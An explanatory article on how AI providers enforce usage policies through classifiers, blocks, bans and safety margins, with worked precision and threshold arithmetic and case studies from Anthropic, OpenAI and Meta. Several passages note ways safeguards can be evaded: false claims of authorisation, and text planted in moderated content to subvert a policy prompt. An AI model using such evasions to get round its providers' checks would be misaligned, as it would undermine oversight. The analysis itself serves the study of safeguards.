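# AI usage policies and what automated enforcement does: blocks, bans, notices and appeals

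## Usage policies, automated enforcement and how they can differ

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is an AI provider's published rules on what people may not do with its products. New versions from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, took effect in November 2026. Staff could read only a small fraction of the traffic these rules govern. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that its checking systems handle trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Most enforcement is therefore done by classifiers, which are models that score how likely a message, file or conversation is to break a rule. A score is only an estimate, so enforcement can stop uses that the written policy allows or miss uses that it forbids. Either kind of difference is an enforcement gap.

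### Whom the rules bind

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, cover all use of the company's services. They forbid uses ranging from weapons development and non-consensual intimate content to academic dishonesty and real-money gambling. People who break the rules may lose access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, effective 12 November, applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people using the Claude apps, businesses that call the model through the API (the interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's), customers of cloud resellers, and end users of products built on Claude. Someone using a travel firm's help bot built on Claude is therefore subject to the policy, even if they have never heard of Anthropic. Anthropic's direct consumers are bound by contract, because the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) incorporate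 the policy and people agree to those terms by using the service.

Some rules allow a use only under certain conditions. Under Anthropic's policy, a business may use Claude to recommend a change of medication only if a qualified person reviews the recommendation before the patient relies on it and the patient learns that AI produced it. Whether that use complies depends on what happens in the clinic after the text has left Anthropic's servers. The rules also vary somewhat between customers. OpenAI grants named partners case-by-case exceptions, and Anthropic may tailor its restrictions by contract for certain government customers.

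Policies also differ between providers. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. All five prohibited illegal activity, incitement to violence, endangering children and abuse of the platform. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a rule on developing weapons, and only Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google prohibited sexually explicit content. The researchers found the terms "often both highly specific yet vague", which left users guessing at what the company meant. The wording has changed since, although Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of that company's latest changes as clarifications. When a rule is vague, nobody can say how far enforcement departs from it without first settling what it covers.

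### One request on its way through

Suppose a security engineer asks Claude for working exploit code to use against a server that her employer owns and has authorised her to test. Anthropic's policy forbids exploiting vulnerabilities without the system owner's authorisation but expressly allows for authorised work, so her request is permitted, although an intruder could type the same words.

The engineer may first encounter a refusal from the model itself. Anthropic trains Claude to decline help with harmful illegal activities and to recognise attempts to produce malicious code. If Claude declines, she receives an ordinary text reply and can answer it, add context or rephrase.

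Real-time classifiers run alongside the model. At Anthropic, these are separate versions of Claude, each prompted or fine-tuned to detect one kind of harm, and several run at once. A flag is a score high enough that the system registers it, and the threshold is the score above which the system acts. In Microsoft's Azure cloud service, for example, when a prompt or an answer exceeds the severity threshold for a category such as violence, the system stops the request and returns an error naming the category. Customers can change the settings.

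Automated enforcement can be mild. When a classifier suspects spam or malware, Anthropic's system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer and let the conversation continue. It can also block an output, which means stopping or limiting that one response while the account stays open. As an intermediate step, OpenAI's system holds back a response while it runs further checks, then either releases the text or sends nothing.

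Anthropic's guide for developers, *Handle streaming refusals*, uses the word "refusal" both for a block by the classifier and for the model's own decision to decline. A block ends the response with a machine-readable stop code and a category such as "cyber", whereas the model's own refusal is normal prose with no such code. After a block, the developer has to remove or reword the offending turn, or clear the conversation, because continuing unchanged brings further blocks. Anthropic also suggests retrying the request on a different Claude model, which is consistent with its statement that a block is not a finding of guilt. OpenAI makes the same point in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

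Account review happens later and covers more than one message. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can expose an influence operation in which no single message looks bad. An older, undated Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, says that rules and thresholds trigger automatic action, while people handle edge cases and audit the classifiers. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* is less firm, saying that staff "may review" flagged content. The results of a review can also affect the real-time checks. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate the policy. If the system has counted the engineer's earlier requests as violations, her tenth request could meet a stricter filter than her first, even if the wording is the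 same.

The last layer is the ban, which means suspending or closing an account or an organisation's access. For businesses using GPT-5 through its API, OpenAI sets out a sequence:

1. The system sorts each request by level of risk.
2. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning email.
3. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

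If a developer labels each end user with a stable identifier, OpenAI can block one user without blocking the whole firm. Bans also vary in length. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to some models when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a set threshold, and it distinguishes temporary safety suspensions of accounts from permanent closures.

A refusal comes from the model's training, a block from a classifier's score on a single exchange, and a ban from an account's record, sometimes with a person's judgement added. Any of them can occur without the others. For example, a user whose requests all went through may still be banned when a later review finds a pattern in the account's record.

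### Counting a classifier's mistakes

Three measures describe how well a classifier sorts messages. The table uses 1,000 invented messages, 100 of which break a rule. This is a far higher share than a real service would receive.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Permitted | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of permitted messages that the classifier flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged messages that break the rule (80 of 125, or 64%). Recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 80%).

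A provider could truthfully report either that this classifier wrongly flags one in twenty permitted messages or that more than a third of its flags are wrong. The first figure is useful to an ordinary user wondering how often the system will interrupt her, while an employee who must decide whether to punish the people behind 125 flags needs the second.

Bans need separate measures. The wrongful-ban rate is the share of all bans that the written policy did not justify, whether or not the user appealed. The overturn rate is the share of filed appeals that reverse the ban. A provider can calculate the overturn rate from its appeal records, but it is not a substitute for the wrongful-ban rate because it excludes banned users who never appealed.

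All of these figures depend on someone having correctly sorted the cases into violations and permitted uses. If the people labelling the messages follow internal instructions stricter than the published policy, a classifier can have 100% precision and still block messages the policy allows.

### Three forms of gap

Over-enforcement is stopping or punishing use that the written policy allows. The engineer with her authorised test is the standard case, and it can still happen to her after a provider has checked who she is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the cyber safeguards for vetted security professionals, but the company warns members that they may still run into refusals and blocks on allowed work.

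Under-enforcement means failing to act on use that the written policy forbids. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its policy already prohibited this, though the relevant rules were spread across several sections. These cases are public because Anthropic eventually found them. Undetected misuse leaves no comparable record, so a count of detected operations gives only a minimum and is little help in estimating the total.

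Sometimes a provider enforces a rule that the policy does not state. Anthropic's policy forbids users to infringe intellectual property. Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* describes a broader filter, which is generally meant to keep Claude from reproducing any pre-existing material, because Claude's purpose is to generate new content. A teacher who asks for the full text of a poem long out of copyright infringes nothing, but the filter is meant to prevent that kind of output. Anthropic explains this restriction on a help page, but it does not appear in the policy that users agree to follow.

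The teacher's case could count as over-enforcement, since the policy allows what she asked for, but it needs a different remedy. The engineer's block is a mistake by the system's own standard, and a better classifier would make fewer such mistakes. The filter that stops the poem works as intended, so greater accuracy would only make it stop such requests more reliably. To make the filter and the policy match, the provider has to change the filter's purpose or write the restriction into the policy.

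### From approval to detection

In the early years of its API business, before it relied on monitoring traffic, OpenAI decided in advance which developers could launch which applications. Its policy changelog records "detailed case-by-case requirements" in March 2021 and a document reorganised around "App Review" a year later. Developers filled in a form before launch, and OpenAI typically replied within two business days, either approving the application, asking for more information or, in some cases, rejecting it.

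OpenAI ended pre-launch review in two steps in the autumn of 2022. On 25 October it told developers that they no longer needed to wait for approval after submitting an application, as long as they complied with the policies. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT was released, it dropped registration altogether and announced that it would use "a combination of automated and manual methods to monitor for policy violations". A developer copied OpenAI's reasoning into the company's forum, in the thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. OpenAI believed the change would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less friction at the start. The following March, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* credited the end of pre-launch review to better automated monitoring, but neither statement included figures.

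There is still a fair argument for moving from prior approval to monitoring. Monitoring can show what users type into a product, while an application form, even an honestly completed one, only describes what the developer intends to build. But the move also changed the effect of mistakes. Under prior approval, a wrong decision delayed or prevented a launch, and the developer knew about it within days. Under monitoring, a wrong decision disrupts a running product or a person halfway through a piece of work. It is also based on a classifier's reading of a few messages, whereas the reviewer had a description of the whole project.

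Prior approval has since returned for narrow, high-risk uses. OpenAI's November 2026 policies require it for national security, law enforcement and intelligence work, and for platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic aims to decide applications for the lowest tier of its cyber programme in two days, a target similar to the one for OpenAI's old form. The engineer wants to do exploit development, which belongs to a middle tier open only to organisations. The target there is two weeks, but waits are currently longer. Approval adjusts the safeguards, but the usage policy still applies in full, so two customers bound by the same written rule can face different filters.

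### How this differs from social media moderation

Automated enforcement of AI usage policies relies on classifiers, thresholds, warnings and bans, much like moderation on a social network. Unlike a social media post, though, a conversation with a chatbot is normally private, and its only reader is the person who typed the request.

An AI provider cannot recall an answer that the user has already read, which is one reason to hold text back while a check runs. A platform that hosts posts, by contrast, can take a post down after publication, limit who sees it, or restore it if the decision was wrong. OpenAI lists some similar measures, such as disabling the sharing of content, hiding a custom chatbot from its store and removing forum posts, but these apply to features where other people can see what a user has made.

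Readers of a public post can report it, and the person it defames or threatens may be among them. OpenAI accepts such reports too, but a private chat usually has no third party who could make one. A scam victim sees the fraudulent email but not the conversation in which somebody drafted it, and she will probably complain to her bank. Blocked users know that something has happened to them and can protest, so a provider that relied on complaints to judge its system would hear much more about over-enforcement than under-enforcement.

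The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) reflects concern for users who lose content or access. It sets duties on notices, appeals and reporting. A service covered by the DSA that restricts a user's content or account must give that user a statement of reasons, a notice explaining the decision.

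## Turning a written rule into a classifier's instructions

Companies write usage policies for people, who can ask what a phrase covers or argue about a hard case. A classifier has to sort every message it receives, including messages the policy's drafters never imagined, so someone has to write more detailed instructions or collect examples for it. These may cover more or less than the original policy sentence. If they do, a notice that cites the policy may give the wrong reason for a block.

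At Anthropic, the Safeguards team both designs the usage policy and enforces it, so differences between the written rule and the classifier probably don't come from one department misreading another.

### From a sentence to a category

The work starts with a longer internal document that defines what the policy sentence covers. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, a set of rules that separate content a classifier should block from content it should allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised one for Claude Fable 5, a model it had released that June. Staff rewrote the rules with detailed exceptions for benign uses and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then built new training data from the constitution, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally fired on harmful requests and on dual-use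 research (work that could help produce either a cure or a weapon) while letting through more ordinary questions than before.

Training data of this kind consists of messages that a person or another model has labelled by applying the definition to each one. Models that do the labelling have biases. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys research in which chat models tuned on human feedback marked too many messages as abusive. The researchers who found this blamed safety training, which encourages such models to err on the side of caution. Some models without that tuning marked too few. A classifier trained on either set of labels will tend to reproduce the bias.

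A company can also skip the training set and put the definition in a prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual form, in which the prompt combines a task instruction, the policy and the content to be judged, and the model returns a label, a probability and its reasoning. The paper's sample prompt also includes the user's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts. Whoever designs the prompt therefore decides how much information the model receives about the person as well as the message.

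Anthropic uses both fine-tuned and prompted classifiers. When a rule changes, a fine-tuned classifier needs new data and retraining, whereas staff can edit a prompted classifier's instructions and the change takes effect at once.

OpenAI lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among its methods but doesn't say which rules each one enforces. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, which suits them to applying a written policy. Hash-matching reduces a file to a short fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known files. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the company checks uploaded images this way against databases of known child sexual abuse material. A blocklist stops anything on a prepared list, such as a word or a web address. With hashes and blocklists, a person has already judged that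 exact item, and the machine only has to recognise it. This leaves little room for misreading the rule, but a new image has no fingerprint in the database, so a classifier still has to assess it.

The last step, the output category, leaves out much of the policy's detail. Anthropic's section on computer systems contains eight prohibitions and a paragraph of exceptions, but a developer whose request the classifier stops may get back only the category "cyber".

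### "Without authorization"

One of those eight prohibitions is on using Claude to discover or exploit vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner". Anthropic exempts lawful security work that the owner has authorised, such as the engineer's test of her employer's server. It also exempts work on systems the user owns or operates, and work within the scope of an authorised bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

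A chat normally shows what the user wants done and little else. The engineer's authorisation is in a contract or an email. She can tell Claude about it, but an intruder can make the same claim, and intruders would soon learn to do so if the classifier accepted it. A pasted letter of permission has the same weakness. Text can sometimes reveal that authorisation is missing, for instance when a user mentions that the server belongs to a former business partner who has locked him out, but it can hardly ever prove that authorisation exists. The policy depends on whether the user is authorised, and a labeller with only the transcript cannot determine that.

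She can say what kind of work the message asks for, and that becomes the stand-in. Anthropic has published the four categories into which it trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers to sort requests:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, evading antivirus software, hidden channels for controlling malware | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, bug bounties | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
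| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Patching, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Each category on the classifier's list describes a task. Anthropic acknowledges that in the high-risk dual-use category, legitimate and harmful work differ only in who is doing it and under what authorisation, and it blocks both. The list departs far from the written rule on bug bounties, which the usage policy explicitly permits and the list includes among the things to block. Even the prohibited category includes work that defenders do regularly, such as evading detection tools. Anthropic blocks this work because the potential harm is high and real attackers often do it too, whereas the usage policy forbids bypassing such tools only when the user lacks authorisation.

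Sorting by task also lets violations through. Someone who asks Claude to look for simple flaws in a stranger's web application breaks the policy, but the task is in the low-risk category, so he may well get help.

Whether vulnerability finding is blocked also depends on a test that the policy does not mention. Anthropic aims to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models could not easily find. The same request could therefore go from blocked to allowed because a rival company has released a better model. This test makes sense as a measure of what an attacker gains by using Claude, but it is unrelated to whether the owner has given permission.

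Information about whether a target's owner has agreed to a test has to come from outside the conversation. Anthropic gathers some of this information through its verification programme, which asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic learns about the team and its habits this way, but still can't see whether the owner of a particular target has agreed.

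### "Sustained and needless"

Authorisation is a reasonably clear concept, even though it is hard to detect. Anthropic's policy also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, which is difficult to enforce because the wording is open to interpretation. According to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026), the company said the ban would apply only in extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose", and would not cover common kinds of frustration, pushback, dark creative themes or model testing.

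Suppose a labeller has a transcript in which a user insults Claude in forty consecutive messages. The insults look sustained, but two a day for a month might be sustained as well, and nobody could tell that from a single conversation. The labeller therefore needs to know whether she is judging a message, a chat or an account. She also needs to know whether the forty insults count if the user was trying throughout to get a spreadsheet fixed.

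"Needless" is harder for the labeller to apply. A novelist may be rehearsing a scene with a violent father without saying so. A researcher testing how Claude responds to abuse has good reason not to mention the test, because that could change the response. If the purpose must be visible in the transcript, the labeller will mark both as violators, but if any purpose she can imagine is enough, she will mark almost nobody. Whoever writes the instructions has to choose a point between these, and the published clause doesn't specify where. The user also couldn't settle the matter by producing a document, as the engineer could with her contract.

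Labellers disagree about abuse even when the target is a person. In research that Kath and colleagues survey, labellers reached only moderate agreement on statements whose toxicity was implicit. Another study found that labellers with certain psychological traits marked significantly more messages as harmful. When the target is a model, labellers also can't rely on the usual check of asking whether the remark would hurt the target.

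For now, the consequences of a wrong label seem minor. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that the main sanction is for Claude to end the conversation and that the new rule does not explicitly mention bans. However, the policy's general terms allow Anthropic to suspend or close the account of anyone it suspects of breaking any rule. If Anthropic used the cruelty label to suspend or close accounts, the label's definition would need to be much tighter.

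### Giving the model the policy itself

Each rewriting of a rule can change it, so an alternative is to give a capable model the written policy and have it apply the policy directly. Researchers call this policy-as-prompt. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of safety categories as part of its input, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, whose weights anyone can download, reasons about whatever policy a developer supplies.

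Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a prompt alone cannot govern moderation. They rely on reasoning and earlier work, and report no experiments or measurements of their own. One technical reason they give is that the model is supposed to prioritize instructions from the company that built it over a moderation prompt, so what looks like a hard rule may conflict with instructions that rank above it. Another is that users can try to subvert the prompt by planting text in the content being moderated.

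Specialists, moderators and community members normally work out what a rule means by discussing difficult cases. A prompt has to convey that meaning in a single text written for a machine, and a community may reword its own rules so that the machine misapplies them less often. Neumann and colleagues recommend testing how decisions change when the prompt changes, adding disclosure and accountability measures, and using models only to assist human decisions.

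Their point about the stack matters most to a developer or volunteer community using somebody else's model. An AI provider that moderates with its own model controls the top layer, so the point is less of a concern. Their point about compression applies fully to providers, as the authorisation clause shows.

For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky in four sets of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky had already labelled, unlabelled posts that resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's categories, and a third settled disagreements. The team then gave several models either the category descriptions alone or the descriptions plus the reasons behind the rules, the detailed rules with their exceptions, or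 both.

With descriptions alone, the models flagged far more of the random posts than the human judges did. The detailed rules roughly halved the flagging and improved F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall, by up to 25%. We would expect this if exceptions determine much of what a policy allows. A classifier given "exploiting vulnerabilities" without the paragraph on authorised testing is likely to over-enforce.

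Even with the whole policy, the models made many mistakes. On random posts the best of them, Gemini 3.5, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, so nearly half of its flags were wrong by the researchers' own labels. Bluesky's existing system had a precision of 1.00 but a recall of 0.12. These figures are rough because only 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke a rule. The researchers also had to take the detailed rules from Hive, a vendor whose software assigns some of Bluesky's labels, because Bluesky does not publish the ones its human moderators use. Public posts are also shorter and simpler than many chats with an AI system.

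Majumdar and colleagues gave two models the same policy and asked them to cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had labelled. About 40% of the 177 rules were never cited by either model. When one model classified a post as rude and the other classified it as safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions to it. Citations that a model writes on request may not reveal what drove its decision, but this split looks like a familiar one between human moderators.

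*Case as Judge* (2026) also reports that minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can alter decisions about the same content. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models treat slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, found low agreement with human judgements. Adding definitions to the prompt improved some decisions and made others worse, and often led models to restate the definition instead of considering the context. Making a rule clearer to human readers therefore does not necessarily make it a better instruction for a model, so a provider has to test each edit.

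Specialised models may also have trouble applying a new written policy. In the Bluesky tests, a version of Llama Guard scored an F1 of 0.14 on random posts, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap. Its further training seems to have fixed one set of definitions so firmly that new written ones had little effect.

### Mistakes and safety margins

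The problems described so far can arise even when a provider tries to match its policy exactly, but sometimes a provider deliberately makes its classifier stricter than its policy. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set its cyber classifiers to flag requests it knew were likely to be benign. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and only requests that look very clearly safe pass. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and a retrained classifier announced in that June post flagged even more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

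Anthropic calls these blocks false positives, which is statistically correct but can mislead. A user whose debugging request fails cannot tell whether the classifier misjudged it or did what the company intended. As with the filter that stops the teacher's poem, the block ends only when the company decides to change what the classifier stops. But a more accurate classifier lets the company use a narrower margin. After the biology rewrite in August, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 handed a biology question to a weaker model in about 85% fewer cases in its tests.

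The engineer's exploit request to Fable 5 fits neither description. Anthropic put exploit development in a category it meant to block, so blocking her request is not a misjudgement and needs no margin. Such a block is a mistake only if Anthropic has approved the person for the work.

Some blocks don't enforce any policy rule. Anthropic also blocks a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, including designing machine-learning chips and infrastructure for training across many machines. The usage policy restricts training an AI model on Claude's outputs, but it doesn't ban designing chips. These safeguards are meant to withhold the abilities of Mythos, Anthropic's more capable and more restricted line of models, regardless of what the user intends to do with them. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of the Fable 5 restrictions who argued that concentrating such capabilities slows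 scientific and technological progress.

Anthropic now acknowledges in its policy that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation", but its automated messages have not always reflected this. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton quotes a message saying that his request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". Anthropic approved him for dual-use security work a few days after he applied to the verification programme. That approval does not prove that his original request was permitted, but the message had presented a classifier's category as if it were a finding under the policy.

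### Is a margin justified?

Anthropic argues for a margin because the harm could be severe and a user's intent is hard to judge. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Someone planning a weapon can present the work as research of this kind. If one wrongly answered request could contribute to a catastrophe and one wrongly blocked request delays a scientist by an afternoon, it is reasonable to accept many wrong blocks to prevent one wrong answer. A margin also gives some protection against users who try to trick the classifier, since those who get slightly past the boundary reach only material that was probably harmless. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months.

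This argument sets no limit, because almost any topic in biology or computing has some path to a disaster severe enough to justify a margin of any width. Choosing a width requires an estimate of how much more harm a wider margin would prevent, and Anthropic's announcements do not give one. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. Two months later, the company could let most of the harmless ones through while still generally catching the dangerous ones, so much of the original width reflected an unfinished classifier. The wide margin may have been a sensible way to release a model early, but the danger of the blocked questions did not require it. However, when a request hit the biology margin, Opus 5, a less capable model, answered it, so users usually got a weaker answer rather than none.

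The objection in principle is that an unpublished rule governs users. They accept a policy that permits authorised testing, but a stricter rule they have never seen decides what they can do. They cannot plan around it, and contesting it is hard because showing that they complied with the policy does not show that the classifier was wrong. The company can also change the rule by retraining a model, without changing the text that users agreed to.

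Anthropic can reply that it has published a good deal. Its list of cyber categories is longer and more specific than the policy's section on the subject, although the list describes intended behaviour that may change and leaves out the constitution and the labelled examples. Publishing those in full would show attackers exactly where the boundary lies. A provider may also refuse a service without accusing anyone, just as a pharmacist may refuse to sell a large quantity of a legal chemical.

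That reply works for a block but much less well for a ban. Anthropic may already apply stricter filters to users who repeatedly violate its policy, and the words "by itself" still allow a block to count as part of the evidence against a user. If blocks from the margin enter an account's record as violations, the company is punishing people for requests it expected to be harmless when it set the boundary. To avoid this, it has to record with each block whether the request appeared to break the policy or only fell within the margin, which a single category such as "cyber" does not show.

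## Setting the threshold when violations are rare

A classifier trained on exactly the published policy, with no safety margin, would still flag some permitted conversations. If violations are rare, even a tiny false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a model, and 1 in 10,000 breaks a rule. (All figures here are invented.) That makes 10,000 violating conversations and 99,990,000 permitted ones. A classifier with 95% recall catches 9,500 of the violations. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 100,000 permitted conversations, so only about 9% of its flags are correct.

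The general formula, where p is the share of conversations that break a rule, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, is:

precision = (r × p) / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is very small, precision reaches one half only if the false positive rate f falls to about r × p, which here is just under 0.01%. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the classifier makes about 10,000 wrong flags and its precision is 49%. For nine in ten flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only one in every 95,000 permitted conversations. The classifier in the earlier table had a precision of 64% when a tenth of messages broke a rule, but on this traffic only one in 626 of its flags would be right.

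Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is misleading when violations are rare. If 0.01% of cases are violations, a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate is about 99.9% accurate, but a system that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

### When flags add up

Someone who sends 1,000 permitted messages to a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate will get one wrong flag on average. If the errors are independent, her chance of getting no flags is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one. Her chance of three or more is about 8%, so a provider that suspended accounts after three flags would wrongly suspend about 80 of every 1,000 such users.

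Heavy users face a much greater risk. The chance of three or more flags is about 0.015% for someone who sends 100 permitted messages and 99.7% for someone who sends 10,000. Counting flags per thousand messages would correct for this, but a violator could then lower their rate by sending many harmless messages.

However, mistakes are correlated. The security engineer asks about exploits every working day, and a classifier that wrongly flags her first request will probably flag the next one too, because the subject and vocabulary are the same. The same could happen to a toxicologist or a crime novelist. Flags can also accumulate within a single conversation, since a user who continues unchanged after a block gets more blocks.

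Suppose 1,000 users each send 1,000 permitted messages and receive 1,000 wrong flags in total, again a rate of 0.1%. Ten of them are security testers, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their messages, compared with about 0.05% for the other 990 users. Each tester gets around 50 flags and will almost certainly reach a three-flag limit, while only about 15 of the others will. Total wrongful suspensions are about 25, down from 80 when the flags were spread evenly. A provider watching only the total would think things had improved, even though each tester's risk had risen from 8% to nearly 100% because of her job.

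Real violators also repeat themselves, so a provider has good reason to look at repeated flags, but it should not count three flags with one cause as three separate pieces of evidence. It can have a person review the first flag and, if the reviewer clears it, leave later flags of the same kind out of the count. Advance notice also helps, as when OpenAI warns an organisation before cutting off its access to GPT-5.

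### What to do at each score

In the opening example, the false positive rate fell tenfold while recall stayed at 95%, which requires a better classifier. Raising the threshold on the same classifier reduces wrong flags but also lets more violations through. The next table divides the flags from the 0.1% case by score, again with invented numbers.

| Score | Violating conversations | Permitted conversations | Share violating |
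|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |
| Middle | 3,000 | 9,500 | 24% |
| Low | 1,500 | 90,000 | 1.6% |
| Not flagged | 500 | 99.9 million | under 0.001% |

The classifier's overall precision of 9% doesn't describe any of these bands well, so a provider should choose an action for each band. An action is worth taking when q × B is greater than (1 − q) × C, where q is the share of conversations at that score that break a rule, B is the harm the action prevents when the user is breaking a rule, and C is the harm it causes when the user isn't. If blocking a violation prevents 99 times as much harm as a wrongful block causes, the provider should block whenever q is above 1%, which includes the low band.

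A classifier's test results don't give the values of B and C. Platformer's *Facebook admits its mistakes* (2022) quotes content moderation scholar Evelyn Douek, who argues that some mistakes are unavoidable, so people have to decide how many to accept and "which kinds of errors should be preferred".

Logging a score without taking further action is defensible even in the low band, where permitted conversations outnumber violating ones 60 to 1. It does little harm as long as staff do not later treat the log as a list of violations.

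A warning suits rules that people often break without knowing it, because an honest user can then correct the mistake. Three out of four warnings in the middle band would go to people who had done nothing wrong, so the message should say that a request may have broken a rule. In the low band nearly every warning would be wrong, and people would soon ignore them. Warnings do little to stop a deliberate attacker, who learns from them which wording the classifier caught.

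A permitted user who is blocked loses one answer. A provider can defend blocking even the low band when the violation is help with a biological weapon, but would struggle to defend the same threshold for academic dishonesty. How many permitted requests a real classifier blocks depends heavily on the subject, as Fable 5's biology margin showed.

Human review is most useful in the middle band, where the score alone leaves it unclear whether a user broke the policy. If the 100 million conversations were one day's traffic and each flag took two minutes to check, reviewing every flag would take about 3,650 hours a day. Reviewing only the middle band would take about 420 hours, or roughly 70 people reading for six hours each. They would read three innocent people's private conversations for every violator's, and in the engineer's case they still could not tell whether the server's owner had agreed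 to the test.

A second automated check is cheaper. If it had the same recall and false positive rate as the first but made its mistakes independently, both checks would flag about 9,000 violating conversations and 100 permitted ones, for a precision of 99%. But two classifiers trained on similar labels will probably share many mistakes. If the second repeated half of the first one's false positives, precision would fall to 15%.

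A ban needs the strongest evidence because a person can lose their work, not just one answer. Automatically banning everyone in the high band would wrongly close 500 accounts, and reviewers could check all 5,500 conversations in under 200 hours. A provider should have a reviewer confirm the violation before banning an account. An immediate automatic suspension is easier to defend if the evidence is an exact match to a known child abuse image, or if serious harm could happen before anyone can review the case. In the second case, the suspension should be temporary.

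### Meta's higher thresholds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would accept less enforcement in return for fewer mistakes. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded action against large-scale spam attacks.

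Some automated systems made too many mistakes, so Meta switched them off while it worked on them. It gave other classifiers more signals, raised the confidence thresholds for removing content, and sometimes added layers of review. For less severe violations, it relied more on user reports before acting.

Relying on reports improves precision because violations are much more common among reported items. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* estimates that the company acted on 38% of the items that EU users reported as illegal. If 38% of conversations broke a rule, the classifier in the opening example would have precision above 99% with its 0.1% false positive rate. An AI provider can rarely rely on reports for private chats.

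Meta said it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* pointed out that Meta had not explained how it calculated the first figure, and that spam removals had fallen from 730 million to 366 million over the same period. A company that removes half as much content at the same precision makes half as many mistakes. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) likewise notes that more enforcement at the same precision means more mistakes.

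Meta first published its precision in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the figure at more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram, so about one removal in ten was still wrong. That is at the better end of the December 2024 estimate, though the two figures may not cover the same removals. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter.

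Progress since then has been modest on Facebook and better on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the rate of mistakes held steady in late 2025, apart from a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June.

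Meanwhile, users saw more of some kinds of violating content. Violent and graphic material on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% in late 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025, which Meta attributed partly to its work to reduce mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026 the figure was 0.20–0.21%. The thresholds don't explain all of that increase. Meta attributes the 2026 rise to real-world events, and during 2025 it changed how reviewers label the samples behind these figures.

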